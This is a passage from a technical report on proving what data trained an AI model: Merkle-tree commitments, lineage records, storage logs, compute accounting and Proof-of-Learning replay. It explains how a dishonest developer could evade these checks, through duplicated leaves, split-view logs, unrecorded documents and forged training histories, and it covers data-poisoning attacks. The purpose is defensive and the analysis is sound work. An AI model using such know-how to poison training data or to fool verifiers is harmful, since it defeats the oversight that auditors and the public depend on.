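Another mistake is to pair the last hash with itself when a level has an odd number of hashes, as Bitcoin's program does. In the simplest case in Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, the lists A, B, C and A, B, C, C have the same root. An attacker could repeat the last transaction in a valid block and send the altered block to a computer on the network. The computer would reject it as invalid, store its hash, and then reject the genuine block because it has the same hash. Bitcoin's developers fixed this after a report in 2012, but variants came back in 2016 and 2023.

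Xu and colleagues use the same duplication rule in their tree for training data, and they don't label leaves and nodes differently. In the example run, this duplication would let the Trainer give a false account. One billion is 512 times 1,953,125, so after nine rounds of pairing the tree has 1,953,125 nodes. Because this number is odd, the program copies the last node, which covers the final 512 documents. A list that repeats those 512 documents at the end therefore has the same root as the list without the repeat. The Trainer could train on them twice and later produce whichever list suited it.

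Laurie and colleagues build the tree without copying any nodes. They fill a left-hand subtree whose size is the largest power of two below the total number of items, then split the remaining items in the same way. For example, seven items divide into four and three, and the three divide into two and one. The number of items determines the shape of the tree, so the Trainer should publish that number with the root.

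Software errors can do as much harm as design errors. Monero Research Lab traced an attack on the cryptocurrency Monero to code that miscalculated a cutoff and left some data out of the hash, so two different blocks could have the same hash even though the hash function was working properly. If a Verifier rebuilds the root with software written independently of the Trainer's, an error like this is likely to show up as a mismatch.

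Finally, the Trainer fixes the order of the leaves. Swapping two documents changes the root, so the tree also commits the Trainer to a sequence. The most useful sequence is the order in which training will read the documents, since that order affects the weights. The protocol by Choi and colleagues can't use this sequence for the leaves because it derives the reading order from the data's hashes. The Trainer would have to hash the documents in some other fixed order first.

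### An inclusion proof on eight leaves

With eight documents, numbered 0 to 7, the tree has three levels above the leaves:

```
                        root
                 /                \
            h0123                  h4567
           /     \                /     \
        h01       h23          h45       h67
       /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
      h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
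```

Suppose the Trainer wants to prove that document 5 is in the tree. It sends the Verifier the document, its salt, its position, and three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The Verifier already has the root and the total number of documents, and computes:

1. h5 = H(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ document 5)
2. h45 = H(0x01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)
3. h4567 = H(0x01 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
4. root = H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)

If the last value equals the published root, document 5 is in the tree at position 5. The Verifier uses the position to decide on which side to put each hash from the proof. In binary, 5 is 101, and the Verifier reads the digits from right to left. For a 1, the hash goes on the left, and for a 0, on the right. The proof therefore works only for position 5, and the Trainer can't reuse it to claim that the document was somewhere else in the training order.

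For the billion documents of the example run, the costs are small:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 2^30 is about 1.07 billion | 30 |
| One inclusion proof | 30 × 32 bytes | 960 bytes at most |
| All leaf hashes | 1 billion × 32 bytes | 32 GB |
| Leaves and inner nodes | about 2 billion × 32 bytes | 64 GB |
| Hashing the text | 8 TB at an assumed 1 GB per second per core | 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 core-hours |
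| Hashing the inner nodes | 1 billion × 65 bytes at the same speed | about 65 seconds |

The complete tree takes up less than 1% as much space as the text. The Trainer could store even less by keeping one hash for every 1,024 documents, about 31 megabytes in all, and rehashing 8 megabytes of text whenever somebody asked for a proof. To check the data during training, a developer could hash every document as the training program reads it. Each step of the example run reads 16 megabytes, which one core can hash in 16 milliseconds, so the computation required is not an obstacle.

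### Publishing the root, and logs that only grow

The Trainer should publish the root before training starts. After training, a Trainer can build a new tree in a few hours that leaves out anything it would rather not list, and every inclusion proof from that tree will verify. An independent timestamp shows that the root existed by a certain date, but the Verifier also needs to know when training began and to check that the Trainer registered only one root for the run. Otherwise the Trainer could timestamp 50 roots in advance and later present the one that suited it best.

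Some training data doesn't exist when the run starts, such as the responses a model writes during reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning data that a developer may still be collecting during pretraining. The Trainer can add these items to the end of the tree and publish a new root each time, but the Verifier then has to know that nobody changed the older items. Certificate Transparency has to handle the same problem because its logs grow constantly. A log's operator regularly signs the current root, and anyone who holds an old root can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the old tree is the beginning of the new one.

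Suppose the tree of eight documents had only six when the Trainer first published it. The old root was H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45). To show that it has only added documents 6 and 7, the Trainer sends h45, h67 and h0123. The Verifier combines h0123 with h45 and should get the old root. It then combines h45 with h67, puts h0123 to the left of the result and hashes the pair, which should give the new root. Because the same h0123 and h45 lead to both roots, the first six documents are identical in both trees. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit for the length of such a proof. If the Trainer in the example run adds its million fine-tuning examples to the billion pretraining documents, the limit is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

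Several developers could also register their roots in one shared log run by somebody else, whose operator would return a receipt. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard format for receipts, with signed inclusion and consistency proofs for the Certificate Transparency tree. To check an inclusion receipt, the Verifier computes the root from the item and the proof, then checks the operator's signature on that root.

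A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log and show each to a different audience, which security researchers call a split view. An auditor might see a log in which the Trainer registered the root of a clean corpus, while customers see another root for the same run. Entries are only ever added to each version, so every consistency proof succeeds. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can get around their checks in this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. People can detect the deception by comparing the roots they received, because two different signed roots for the same number of entries can't both be correct. The specification calls this comparison "gossip" but doesn't define how to do it. A developer that publishes only a few roots could send each one to several regulators and newspapers on the same day, which would make it much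 harder to give different people different roots.

Trusted hardware alone doesn't stop a provider from showing users a different log from the one it writes to. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every piece of user data an AI service passes on. Both the service and the log run on hardware that can sign a statement about which program it is running. But the provider could start two copies of the genuine log program, write the disclosures to one and show users the other. Both copies would pass the hardware check. To prevent this, the system gives each log its own signing key and ties the AI service to one key. Users check that the service writes to the log with that key and that the records they read are signed with it.

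A dishonest Trainer can do much the same with two trees over training data. It shows the Verifier a tree of acceptable documents, while its data loader reads from a second corpus with its own tree. Someone inspecting the loader would see it check every document against a root, but that root belongs to the second tree. The Verifier therefore needs evidence of which root the loader used, which the published tree can't provide.

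### Proving that an item is absent

People will often want proof that something is not in the record, such as a copyrighted book or a document from a known poisoning campaign. The leaves of an ordinary tree are in training order, so a document could be at any of a billion positions, and an inclusion proof covers only one of them. To prove that the document is absent, the Trainer would have to hand over all 32 gigabytes of leaf hashes, and the Verifier would have to rebuild the root from them and search for the document's hash. An auditor could do this once, but doing it for every author who asks would be impractical.

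Sorting the leaves makes a proof that an item is absent much shorter. Suppose the hashes were small numbers and the sorted list began 12, 27, 45, 61. To show that 30 is absent, the Trainer proves that 27 is in the second position and 45 is in the third, so a sorted list can't contain 30. In the example run, this takes two inclusion proofs, or about 2 kilobytes. The proof works only if the whole list is sorted. A Trainer who put 30 at the end could still produce the same proof, so somebody has to check the order of the full list at least once.

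A sparse Merkle tree has a place for every possible hash, so it doesn't rely on sorting. With SHA-256 there are 2^256 places, nearly all of them empty, and a document's hash determines its place. To prove that a document is absent, the Trainer shows that its place is empty. The path has 256 levels, so a full proof would contain 256 hashes and take up 8 kilobytes. Most of these are hashes of empty branches, which anyone can compute in advance, so with a billion documents the Trainer needs to send only about 30. A dishonest Trainer gains nothing by storing a document in the wrong place, because its inclusion proof would fail.

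Shahid and colleagues built CoSMeTIC on sparse trees so that a patient can find out whether a clinical study used their data. Most earlier systems could prove only that a record was or wasn't in a collection. CoSMeTIC builds a tree for each step of a statistical calculation, so a patient can get a proof that their record was included in, or left out of, a particular test. The case studies, such as comparing two samples or evaluating a logistic regression, involve far simpler calculations than training a language model.

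If the Trainer picks the salts, it can use them to undermine absence proofs. When a document's place in the tree depends on its salted hash, the Trainer can hash the document with a new salt, show that the resulting place is empty, and say nothing about the copy stored under the original salt. CoSMeTIC makes this harder by giving the salt to the patient, but nobody outside the company holds the salt for a web page in a training corpus. The Trainer could calculate places from unsalted hashes, but then outsiders could test guesses about the contents.

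Even a perfect absence proof covers only one exact string of bytes. Suppose a newspaper asks whether the example run used one of its articles. The proof would still succeed if the crawler had saved the page with a different menu, if the Trainer had removed a double space, or if the corpus contained a translation, a paraphrase or a long quotation of the article. Someone planting poison could change a word in each copy, so a Verifier who found one copy could not use its hash to look up the others. Searching for similar text requires access to the text itself.

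### A working example: "Poisoned Acoustics"

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) applies a Merkle tree to a small dataset and tests an attack on it. The dataset holds about 9,600 recordings of Melbourne traffic, used to train a neural network to tell six kinds of vehicle apart by sound. Dahme changed the label on 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, to "car". The trained network classified 95.7% of the trucks in its test set as cars, on average over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up less than 3% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them would barely lower overall accuracy.

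The attack was easier than 0.5% sounds, because the training set had only about 182 trucks and Dahme had mislabelled about a quarter of them. The reported numbers are also not entirely consistent, since another experiment changes 192 truck labels, more than the number of trucks Dahme reports for training. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about larger datasets, but the tree works the same way however often the attack succeeds.

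Each leaf in the tree covers a recording's identifier, its label and the hashes of two files, the original sound and the spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time) that the network learns from:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of sound file ‖ hash of spectrogram)

Including the label in each leaf is the most important choice, because the attack changes neither file, so a tree over the files alone would have the same root before and after it. In Dahme's tree, changing one label from "truck" to "car" changes that leaf, every node above it and the root. The training program rebuilds the root before it loads any data, compares it with the signed one, and stops if they differ.

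The formula as printed has no leaf label and no field lengths. Omitting the label does little harm, because the two file hashes already fill 64 bytes and the identifier makes every leaf longer than an inner node's input. Omitting the lengths could matter if someone reused the format for free text. Dahme's program also verifies the root only at the start. This is reasonable for a few thousand short recordings, but it would miss a file swapped partway through a run of several weeks.

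These checks don't catch a label that was already wrong when the Trainer built the tree. Dahme builds it after generating the spectrograms, and by then people have edited the labels in spreadsheets. If someone changes "truck" to "car" in a spreadsheet, the leaf records "car", the Trainer signs the root, and the training program finds no mismatch. Dahme tries to cover the earlier stages by having each one sign its output before the next one uses it, which would expose a change made between two stages. But Dahme's threat model includes a compromised annotation company and a malicious insider, and either could sign false labels as their normal output. Dahme's claim that the design removes the trust the attacks exploit is therefore too strong, because the Trainer still has to trust whoever assigns the labels, or check a sample of them by listening to the recordings.

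## Recording every route by which data reaches the weights

Dahme's tree covered the recordings and their labels, but its root would have been the same if someone had started the network from poisoned weights. A language model has many more inputs that such a tree can leave out. The first section's training equation has four inputs, and a tree over pretraining documents covers only part of one of them, the ordered batches. A complete lineage record needs an entry for every route in this table.

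| Route into the weights | What the lineage record needs |
|---|---|
| Collection | raw files, addresses, dates, suppliers |
| Filtering and deduplication | code, settings, any model used as a filter, rejected pages |
| Tokenising and packing | vocabulary, sequence boundaries, the exact content and order of batches |
| Mid-training and fine-tuning | examples, number of passes, which tokens count towards the error |
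| Preference labels | both answers, the winner, the annotator, the instructions |
| Reinforcement learning | tasks, the model's responses, tool outputs, graders, scores |
| Synthetic data | the text, the prompt, the model that wrote it |
| Weights from elsewhere | the starting weights, merges, edits, every checkpoint at saving and loading |
| Training program | code, libraries, settings, seeds |

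### From the crawl to the batch

The Trainer should hash raw pages as they arrive. If it hashes only the finished corpus, an investigator who later finds a strange document can't tell whether the page looked like that on the web or somebody changed it afterwards.

Suppose the Trainer in the example run collected three billion pages and kept one billion. A filter removed low-quality pages, and a deduplication program removed near-copies. Quality filters are often small trained models, so the examples used to train the filter affect which pages the large model is trained on. An insider could edit those examples, or lower the threshold for one website, and let poisoned pages into the corpus without writing to it. Deduplication has a similar weakness, because an altered copy of an encyclopaedia article could displace the original. To check these choices, a Verifier has to rerun the programs on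 all three billion pages. The hashes of the two billion rejected pages take up 64 gigabytes, but the text of those pages would take up another 16 terabytes if they were as long as the pages the Trainer kept.

The Trainer then uses a vocabulary file to turn the text into tokens, which it packs into sequences and batches. Swapping the vocabulary file would change the model's input without changing any document's hash. The Trainer can record the result of these steps by hashing each batch exactly as the model receives it. For the 500,000 batches of the example run, these hashes take up only 16 megabytes.

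### Labels, responses and synthetic text

In fine-tuning, a mask selects which tokens count towards the loss, so changing the mask changes what the model learns from the same text. In preference training, swapping the labels on the preferred and rejected answers trains the model to prefer the other one, even though the text of both answers stays the same.

Research on tracking AI systems has paid little attention to labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how developers build such controls into machine-learning operations (MLOps). Its map of the studies by stage has 34 entries for deployment and only one for data labelling. These counts are rough, since the two full-text screeners often disagreed about which studies to include. One system in the review, LIFEDATA, does version annotations and annotator information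 together with the dataset.

For every response the model generates during reinforcement learning, the record needs the task, the model version, the text, the grader and the score. If each response averages 1,000 tokens, the two million responses in one round of the OLMo training would fill 8 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the example run's pretraining text. The Trainer should store the responses rather than rely on regenerating them from a seed, because a small rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it.

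A model that uses tools during these tasks also takes in outside text, such as web pages and error messages. The Trainer should log this text even if the program never trains the model to reproduce it, because the model's responses depend on it.

The grader may be a test program or a reward model, which is a neural network trained on preference labels to predict how people would rate an answer. Editing the grader to favour a certain behaviour changes what the model learns without changing the list of tasks. A reward model therefore needs its own lineage record, including its labels and starting weights.

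The record should also cover any model that writes synthetic training data, because such a model can pass on its traits through text that looks unrelated to them. The Trainer should record the hash of that model's weights, the prompt, and any program that chose among the outputs. If the text came from another company's online service, the Trainer has no weights to hash. It can still record the service's name, the date and the text, but it can't trace the data back any further.

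### Routes that are not datasets

Initial weights taken from another developer's model can carry more data than the entire recorded corpus. Random initial weights are much easier to check, because the Verifier can regenerate them from the recorded seed and program. For other initial weights, *Dataset Identifiers in Machine Learning Model Signature for Lineage Tracing* (Max, 2025) proposes passing the fingerprints of a base model's datasets on to every model derived from it. This helps only if the base model's developer recorded the fingerprints.

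A developer can also average a model's weights with those of another model, or edit them directly to change a fact the model has learned. Neither operation uses a training batch, so even a perfect log of batches would not show either one.

A tampered checkpoint works in much the same way. In a 2026 episode of the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by compromising a checkpoint. The job restarted from the bad copy, and the finished model was less accurate. A Trainer can detect such a change by hashing every checkpoint on saving and again on loading. The hash should also cover the optimiser's state, such as its running averages of past adjustments, because it affects later steps.

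The training program can contain data. A script might hold a few hundred example sentences as constants, or put a fixed instruction in front of every prompt. In distillation, the program trains a model to match a second model's predicted probabilities, so the same documents can produce different weights depending on the second model. Developers also test several checkpoints and keep the best, so the test set has some influence on the final weights even though no training step uses it.

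### Linking outputs to inputs

With this many parts, the Trainer needs a record of how they fit together. It can write a short record for each transformation, listing the hashes of the inputs, the program and the output, and sign it. For the filter in the example run, it might look like this:

```
record 2: filtering
  inputs      root of the 3 billion raw pages
              hash of record 1 (collection)
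  program     hash of the filter's code, weights and settings
  output      root of the 1 billion pages kept
  signature   data team
```

The record for tokenising contains the hash of record 2, the record for pretraining contains the hash of the tokenising record, and so on up to the finished model. Changing a record changes all the later hashes. The records form a graph rather than a tree, because one corpus can feed several models and one model can have several parents. HvCoSS, a system in the review by Nirujan and colleagues, links dataset partitions, preprocessing scripts, settings and weights in such a graph and puts the graph's root on a blockchain.

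The graph is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a supplier admits that one delivery was poisoned, the Trainer can follow the links forward to every model that used it. OpenSSF hopes to do this with GUAC, its tool for mapping the components of software, once developers sign their datasets and models along with links to the inputs.

A signature on a record shows who vouched for the step, but not that they carried it out correctly. Suppose an intruder alters the filter while it runs so that it keeps 250 pages it should have rejected. The code on disk is unchanged, and the data team's system signs a record with the correct hash of that code and the correct root of the pages kept. Every hash and signature is valid. But if a Verifier runs the recorded filter on the recorded pages, the filter rejects the 250 and the resulting root doesn't match the record. A Verifier can check deduplication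 and tokenising the same way, provided the programs give the same output every time, but can't rerun an annotator's judgement. Rerunning these programs takes far less compute than training.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a design that relies less on the signer's honesty. Each step runs on hardware that can attest which software it loaded, and the signed record of each step's output includes the hashes of its inputs' records. In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8% on two fine-tuning pipelines, one for the language model BERT and one for a model that ranks search results. Atlas could not yet fully attest the GPUs that do most of the computation in large training runs, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how much it would slow a pretraining cluster.

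Spoczynski and colleagues also argue that a permanent record of pipeline operations makes undeclared inputs detectable. This holds only if every input passes through a pipeline that Atlas monitors. If a developer trains the starting weights on unmonitored machines, Atlas can accurately record the hash of those weights without recording any of the data used to train them.

### What current tools record

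The standards closest to wide use come from software security. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list of file hashes, which lets users check that they have the files the publisher signed. According to OpenSSF, NVIDIA already signs the models on its hub. A valid signature doesn't show how the model was made. Maruseac and colleagues mention training-data sources only as something to add later. In July 2026, Maruseac still described signed datasets, and signed statements that one model derives from another, as future work.

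The next version is meant to put many signed statements about a model into one file. An early proposal gave each statement its own line, but Maruseac points out that "somebody could just delete a line", and the remaining signatures would still be valid. One remedy is to put the statements in a Merkle tree and sign its root along with the number of statements. This would reveal that a statement had been deleted, but not that someone had failed to write one in the first place.

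Two other standards describe how a file was made. In-toto is a framework for signed statements about the steps of software production. It can check that the expected people carried out the expected steps in order. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines an in-toto statement that lists the inputs, settings and platform used to build a program. Google (2023) argued that training a model is a kind of software build, so the same rules should apply, but acknowledged that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models as inputs.

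Those are the inputs a training record most needs to get right. SLSA has a field for everything a build fetches, called resolvedDependencies. Build Level 3 requires a complete record of the settings a user passes to the platform, but SLSA describes the completeness of resolvedDependencies as "best effort" even at that level. If a training script in the example run downloaded an extra dataset, an SLSA statement could omit it and still comply. The specification also treats the build platform as "trusted to have correctly performed the operation". A draft extension, SLSA's *Dependency provenance*, would record where each listed input came from and what checks it passed on admission. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* advises developers to mark an input as incomplete when their tools can't observe it reliably, and not to copy the declared list into the record as if it had been observed.

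*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that tracks individual training samples instead of whole files. It logs when each sample entered the pipeline, whether it was assigned to training or testing, and when it was used in training. It also estimates how much each sample influenced particular predictions. FG-Trac puts the log entries in a Merkle tree and records the root on a blockchain. A patient could then check when a clinical model used their brain scan and whether anyone had altered the log since.

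Chen and colleagues measured how much time and storage this takes. For a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, a pass over the data took 9.47 seconds instead of 9.31, an increase of under 2%. On two sets of brain scans, training took 2.48 and 2.93 times as long. They attribute the slowdown to logging every batch and storing gradients for the influence estimates. The image classifier's log reached about 1.2 gigabytes for 60,000 images and 100 passes, or roughly 200 bytes per image per pass. At that rate, the log for the example run would be 200 gigabytes, a small addition to 8 terabytes of text.

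The influence estimates would be a much bigger problem. FG-Trac computes a gradient for each training sample at every checkpoint it selects. Doing this for a billion documents at a single checkpoint would take about as much computation as all of pretraining. A Trainer who only wants to record which data it used can leave out the estimates.

FG-Trac identifies a sample by hashing the ID of the person it came from, and Chen and colleagues don't describe any of its five types of log as containing a hash of the sample itself. Somebody could therefore replace a scan without changing its identifier. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that FG-Trac doesn't address operators who bypass or suppress logging before it commits the log. When they recomputed the roots from the log files, all of them matched the roots on the blockchain. This shows that nobody changed the logs after they were committed,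 but the roots would also have matched if an operator had switched off logging for 250 samples.

Everyday practice is well behind these designs. Nirujan and colleagues studied 85 open-source projects that use tools for fairness, privacy or explanation, and found that developers mostly logged training metrics, settings and system performance. In another study, of 53,925 repositories, developers were much more likely to adopt lightweight tools for tracking experiments than tools that manage the whole workflow. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, experiment trackers typically store unauthenticated metadata. Such logs help a team remember what it did, but they are weak evidence if an insider can edit them. Both studies cover open-source code, so they don't show what the largest AI companies do internally.

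### Why the record cannot reveal its own gaps

A Trainer who adds 250 unrecorded documents to the recorded billion can produce the same trees, signatures and logs as an honest Trainer. Any test that uses only these records will give the same result for both runs, so it must be wrong about one of them. If the record also includes a hash of the final weights, that hash will differ between the runs. But the Verifier sees only one of the runs, and would have to repeat the training to know which hash an honest run would have produced.

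Random sampling doesn't help with omissions either. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, designed a protocol called NoCherry, which stops a data owner from choosing which items an auditor sees. The owner first commits to its items, and a public source of random numbers then picks the sample. If the owner selects each item with probability *p* and *k* of the items are bad, the chance of picking at least one bad item is

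1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the Verifier reads about 10,000 of the billion documents, so that *p* is 0.00001. If 250 poisoned documents are in the tree, the chance of reading at least one is about 0.25%. If they are outside the tree, the chance is zero, even if the Verifier reads all billion documents in it. Karamuk and colleagues likewise note that sampling in their protocol shows the quality of the committed items, "not that nothing was left out". They leave it to a separate process to establish that the owner committed to the right set.

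Financial auditors face a similar problem when they look for unpaid bills that a company has left out of its accounts. Checking the recorded bills won't reveal the missing ones, so auditors start from documents the accounts department didn't write, such as suppliers' statements, and look for each item in the accounts. A Verifier of training data likewise needs a list from outside the lineage record.

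### Storage logs and a loader that refuses unlisted data

Storage systems can log which files the training machines opened, and network equipment can log what they downloaded. If the machines opened a file that has no entry in the lineage record, somebody has to explain it. A log of individual files is much more useful than a total of the data read, because 250 documents take up only 2 megabytes of the example run's 8 terabytes. A log of file names alone would still miss poison inside an approved file, since developers usually pack many thousands of documents into one file. To catch it, the log would also need each file's hash at the time it was read.

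Storage logs also show many harmless differences, because machines reread some files after a crash and keep local copies that they can later read without contacting central storage. Administrators at a dishonest company could delete entries, so the logs are independent evidence only if they go straight to somebody outside the training team.

The Trainer can instead stop unlisted data from entering. The data loader hashes the 2,000 documents in each batch, builds a small tree from the hashes, and halts if the root differs from the leaf recorded for that step. Because each leaf belongs to a particular step, the loader also rejects a listed document that appears at the wrong step or more often than recorded. In reinforcement learning, the program can add each response to the log before the loader accepts it for training.

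The loader's check doesn't cover initial weights, an edited grader or sentences in the training script, since none of these passes through the loader as a listed document. The check also works only if nothing else can deliver batches to the training program and no insider can edit the loader. Special hardware may be able to give an outside Verifier evidence that the Trainer used this loader.

### Counting tokens

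The Verifier could also compare the number of tokens in the record with the number the training program processed. In the example run, both should come to 2 trillion, at 4 million tokens a step. The number processed would change as follows:

| Event | Extra tokens processed | Share of 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody adds 250 documents | 500,000 | 0.000025% |
| Somebody replaces 250 documents with others of equal length | 0 | 0% |
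| Somebody adds one million documents | 2 billion | 0.1% |
| The run crashes just before saving a checkpoint | about 4 billion | 0.2% |

In this simplified example, an exact count would reveal the 250 added documents because they would take up an extra eighth of a batch. Real counts are less exact, since programs cut off long documents, fill short sequences with blanks and repeat steps after a crash. If the program saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a crash just before a save can make it repeat 999 steps, which contain about 8,000 times as many tokens as the 250 documents. The Verifier would have to account for every token in all such repeats.

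Even an exact count can't reveal that data was replaced with other data of the same length. Max proposes that the program not save a checkpoint if the size of the training data doesn't match the recorded fingerprints, but this safeguard would miss such a replacement too.

Counting works better for small datasets. In a fine-tuning set of one million examples, 250 additions make up 0.025%, and the team can count examples as well as tokens. Counting is still mainly a check against mistakes and bulk additions, because an attacker who knows about it can remove as much as they add.

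### Accounting for compute

A lineage record could also omit an entire training run, such as the one that produced the initial weights. Training uses specialised chips, so a Verifier could look for missing runs by checking what each chip was doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early version of this idea as a way for governments to enforce rules on large-scale training.

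In the proposal, each chip occasionally saves the part of the model's weights in its memory, and its built-in software stores a hash of the snapshot. The timing is random because a developer who could predict it could load innocent weights just beforehand. The developer also keeps a transcript of every run, with the data, settings and checkpoints, and has to match each snapshot to a transcript. A snapshot without a match points to an undeclared run. To prevent the use of secret chips, governments would track chips from the factory, and inspectors would examine a random sample for tampering.

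The number of inspections depends heavily on the size of the run. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, so the example run needs 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^22 operations. Shavit assumes a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, which would take 972 days on its own. If the developer owns 1,000 chips and spreads the run over a year, it needs fewer than three of them at a time, about 0.27%. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a 30-day period. A single inspection therefore has about a 0.25% chance of finding evidence, and the number of inspections *n* for a 90% chance of success follows from

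1 − (1 − 0.0025)^n = 0.9

which gives about 910 a year, almost one for every chip the developer owns. Under the same assumptions, Shavit calculates 243 for a threshold the size of GPT-3 and 29 for one the size of Google's PaLM. Strictly, these numbers guarantee detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because snapshots from the part before the threshold don't incriminate anyone.

Smaller training jobs are practically undetectable. Fine-tuning the example model on a million examples of 1,000 tokens each would take one such chip about half a day, and training on 250 extra documents would take about 21 seconds. Shavit accepts that the system can't detect runs below a minimum size, since many older chips lack the necessary features and people can also train on consumer hardware. Some monitored chips would also need exemptions, because nobody has a simple way to distinguish training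 from other heavy computation such as climate modelling.

Shavit also left open how a Verifier could check a transcript without repeating the whole run. The protocol by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, from the same year, addresses this problem. The protocol matters for the 250 replaced documents because replacements of equal length leave the number of tokens, steps and chip-hours unchanged. If the developer controls the loader and the storage logs, the remaining evidence is in the checkpoints, which the replacements changed slightly.

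## Checking by replay that the recorded data produced the model

A Verifier who suspects that the Trainer swapped 250 documents can load a checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps on the recorded documents, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the Trainer used other documents, the two sets of weights should differ. Replaying all 500,000 steps of the example run would take as much computation as the training did. Choi and colleagues point out that a government checking every model this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Most methods therefore replay a small part of the run. How well they work depends on how closely an honest replay matches the original, and on whether the replayed part contains any altered steps.

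### Proof-of-Learning and forged training histories

In Proof-of-Learning, the 2021 scheme by Jia and colleagues, the Trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records which batches it used between them. The Verifier repeats the training between a few of the checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved weights. A thief who has only the finished weights would have to forge this record, which was supposed to take at least as much computation as honest training.

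By 2022, other researchers had produced false histories that passed the check. Some began from weights already close to the finished model, and others used altered, invented or reordered training examples. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck*, a framework for checking how scientists trained their models, that producing such a history can take fewer resources than honest training. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri showed on small neural networks that a forged history can support a false claim about the training set, which is the most important result for a record of training data. A Trainer could train on one corpus and then present a plausible history for another, with checkpoints that appear to follow from it.

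Researchers disagree about how practical forgery is. Choi and colleagues note that the forgeries were for small networks, under a protocol that let the Trainer choose the order of the data. They argue that a prescribed order rules out such forgeries, because the Trainer has to finalize its documents before it knows what the weights will be when the model trains on them. Nobody has published a way to make documents that push the weights in a chosen direction regardless of the current weights.

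*OVIG* reports less reassuring results from experiments in which a Trainer steered a real training run towards chosen wrong answers, rather than forging a dataset, and tried to pass a Proof-of-Learning check on the distance between weights. The targets were 100 examples that the model only just got right. With ResNet-152, an image classifier, 60% of the attempts succeeded even when the Verifier had a checkpoint for every step. With Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, none succeeded at that spacing, 31% did with a checkpoint every 400 steps, and all did with one every 2,000. The Trainer can cheat within the check's tolerance, which grows as the checkpoints get further apart.

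### Why an honest replay gives slightly different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many units, and different models of GPU split them differently. The small errors from each training step carry over into the next.

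The Verifier therefore has to allow for some difference. Choi and colleagues measure it relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, meaning the stretch of training between two checkpoints:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / average of ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ and ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the saved checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the result of the replay, and the double bars mean ordinary distance, extended to billions of coordinates. An exact replay has an error of zero. The Verifier can replay a segment several times to measure how much its own results vary, and set the tolerance above that.

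If the noise is large, the tolerance may be so wide that a segment passes even though the Trainer skipped some of the training. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters and generally set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in their own honest replays. For an image classifier, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84 on a very similar scale. In one test, a Trainer skipped the last 15 steps of a 50-step segment. The segment passed because the replay error was 0.58 and the tolerance for that run was 0.65. These numbers don't apply to language models, because the networks were tiny and the safety margin was generous. But swapping a few documents changes a segment far less than skipping 15 of its steps.

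### A seed, a fixed order and a test of memory

The protocol by Choi and colleagues derives the initial weights and the order of the documents from a seed, which the Trainer computes before training:

seed = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r )

The d's are the documents, and r is a 32-bit number that the Trainer picks so that it can do several runs on the same data. The last documents in the prescribed order become the validation set, which the Trainer must leave out of training. In the example run, the Verifier can recompute all of this from the 32 gigabytes of document hashes alone.

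Changing one document changes the seed, so a Trainer who wants to give a false account has to find one whose seed leads to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an infeasible number of guesses. Their argument fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same weights from any starting point, and for large networks it relies on an assumption that they leave to future work.

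To find out whether the checkpoints fit the prescribed order, the Verifier tests what the model remembers. Just after training on a document, a model usually predicts it a little better than similar text it has never seen. With "loss" for the size of the prediction errors, the memorisation of document d at checkpoint W is:

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

In GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, average memorisation of documents was highest at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on them, and then faded. The jump in memorisation between checkpoints therefore shows roughly when the model trained on a document. The Verifier samples documents from a segment and counts how many had a jump larger than the median for the whole corpus. If the claimed order is false, about half of them will exceed the median. With a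 sample of 100, a count of 70 or more would occur by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

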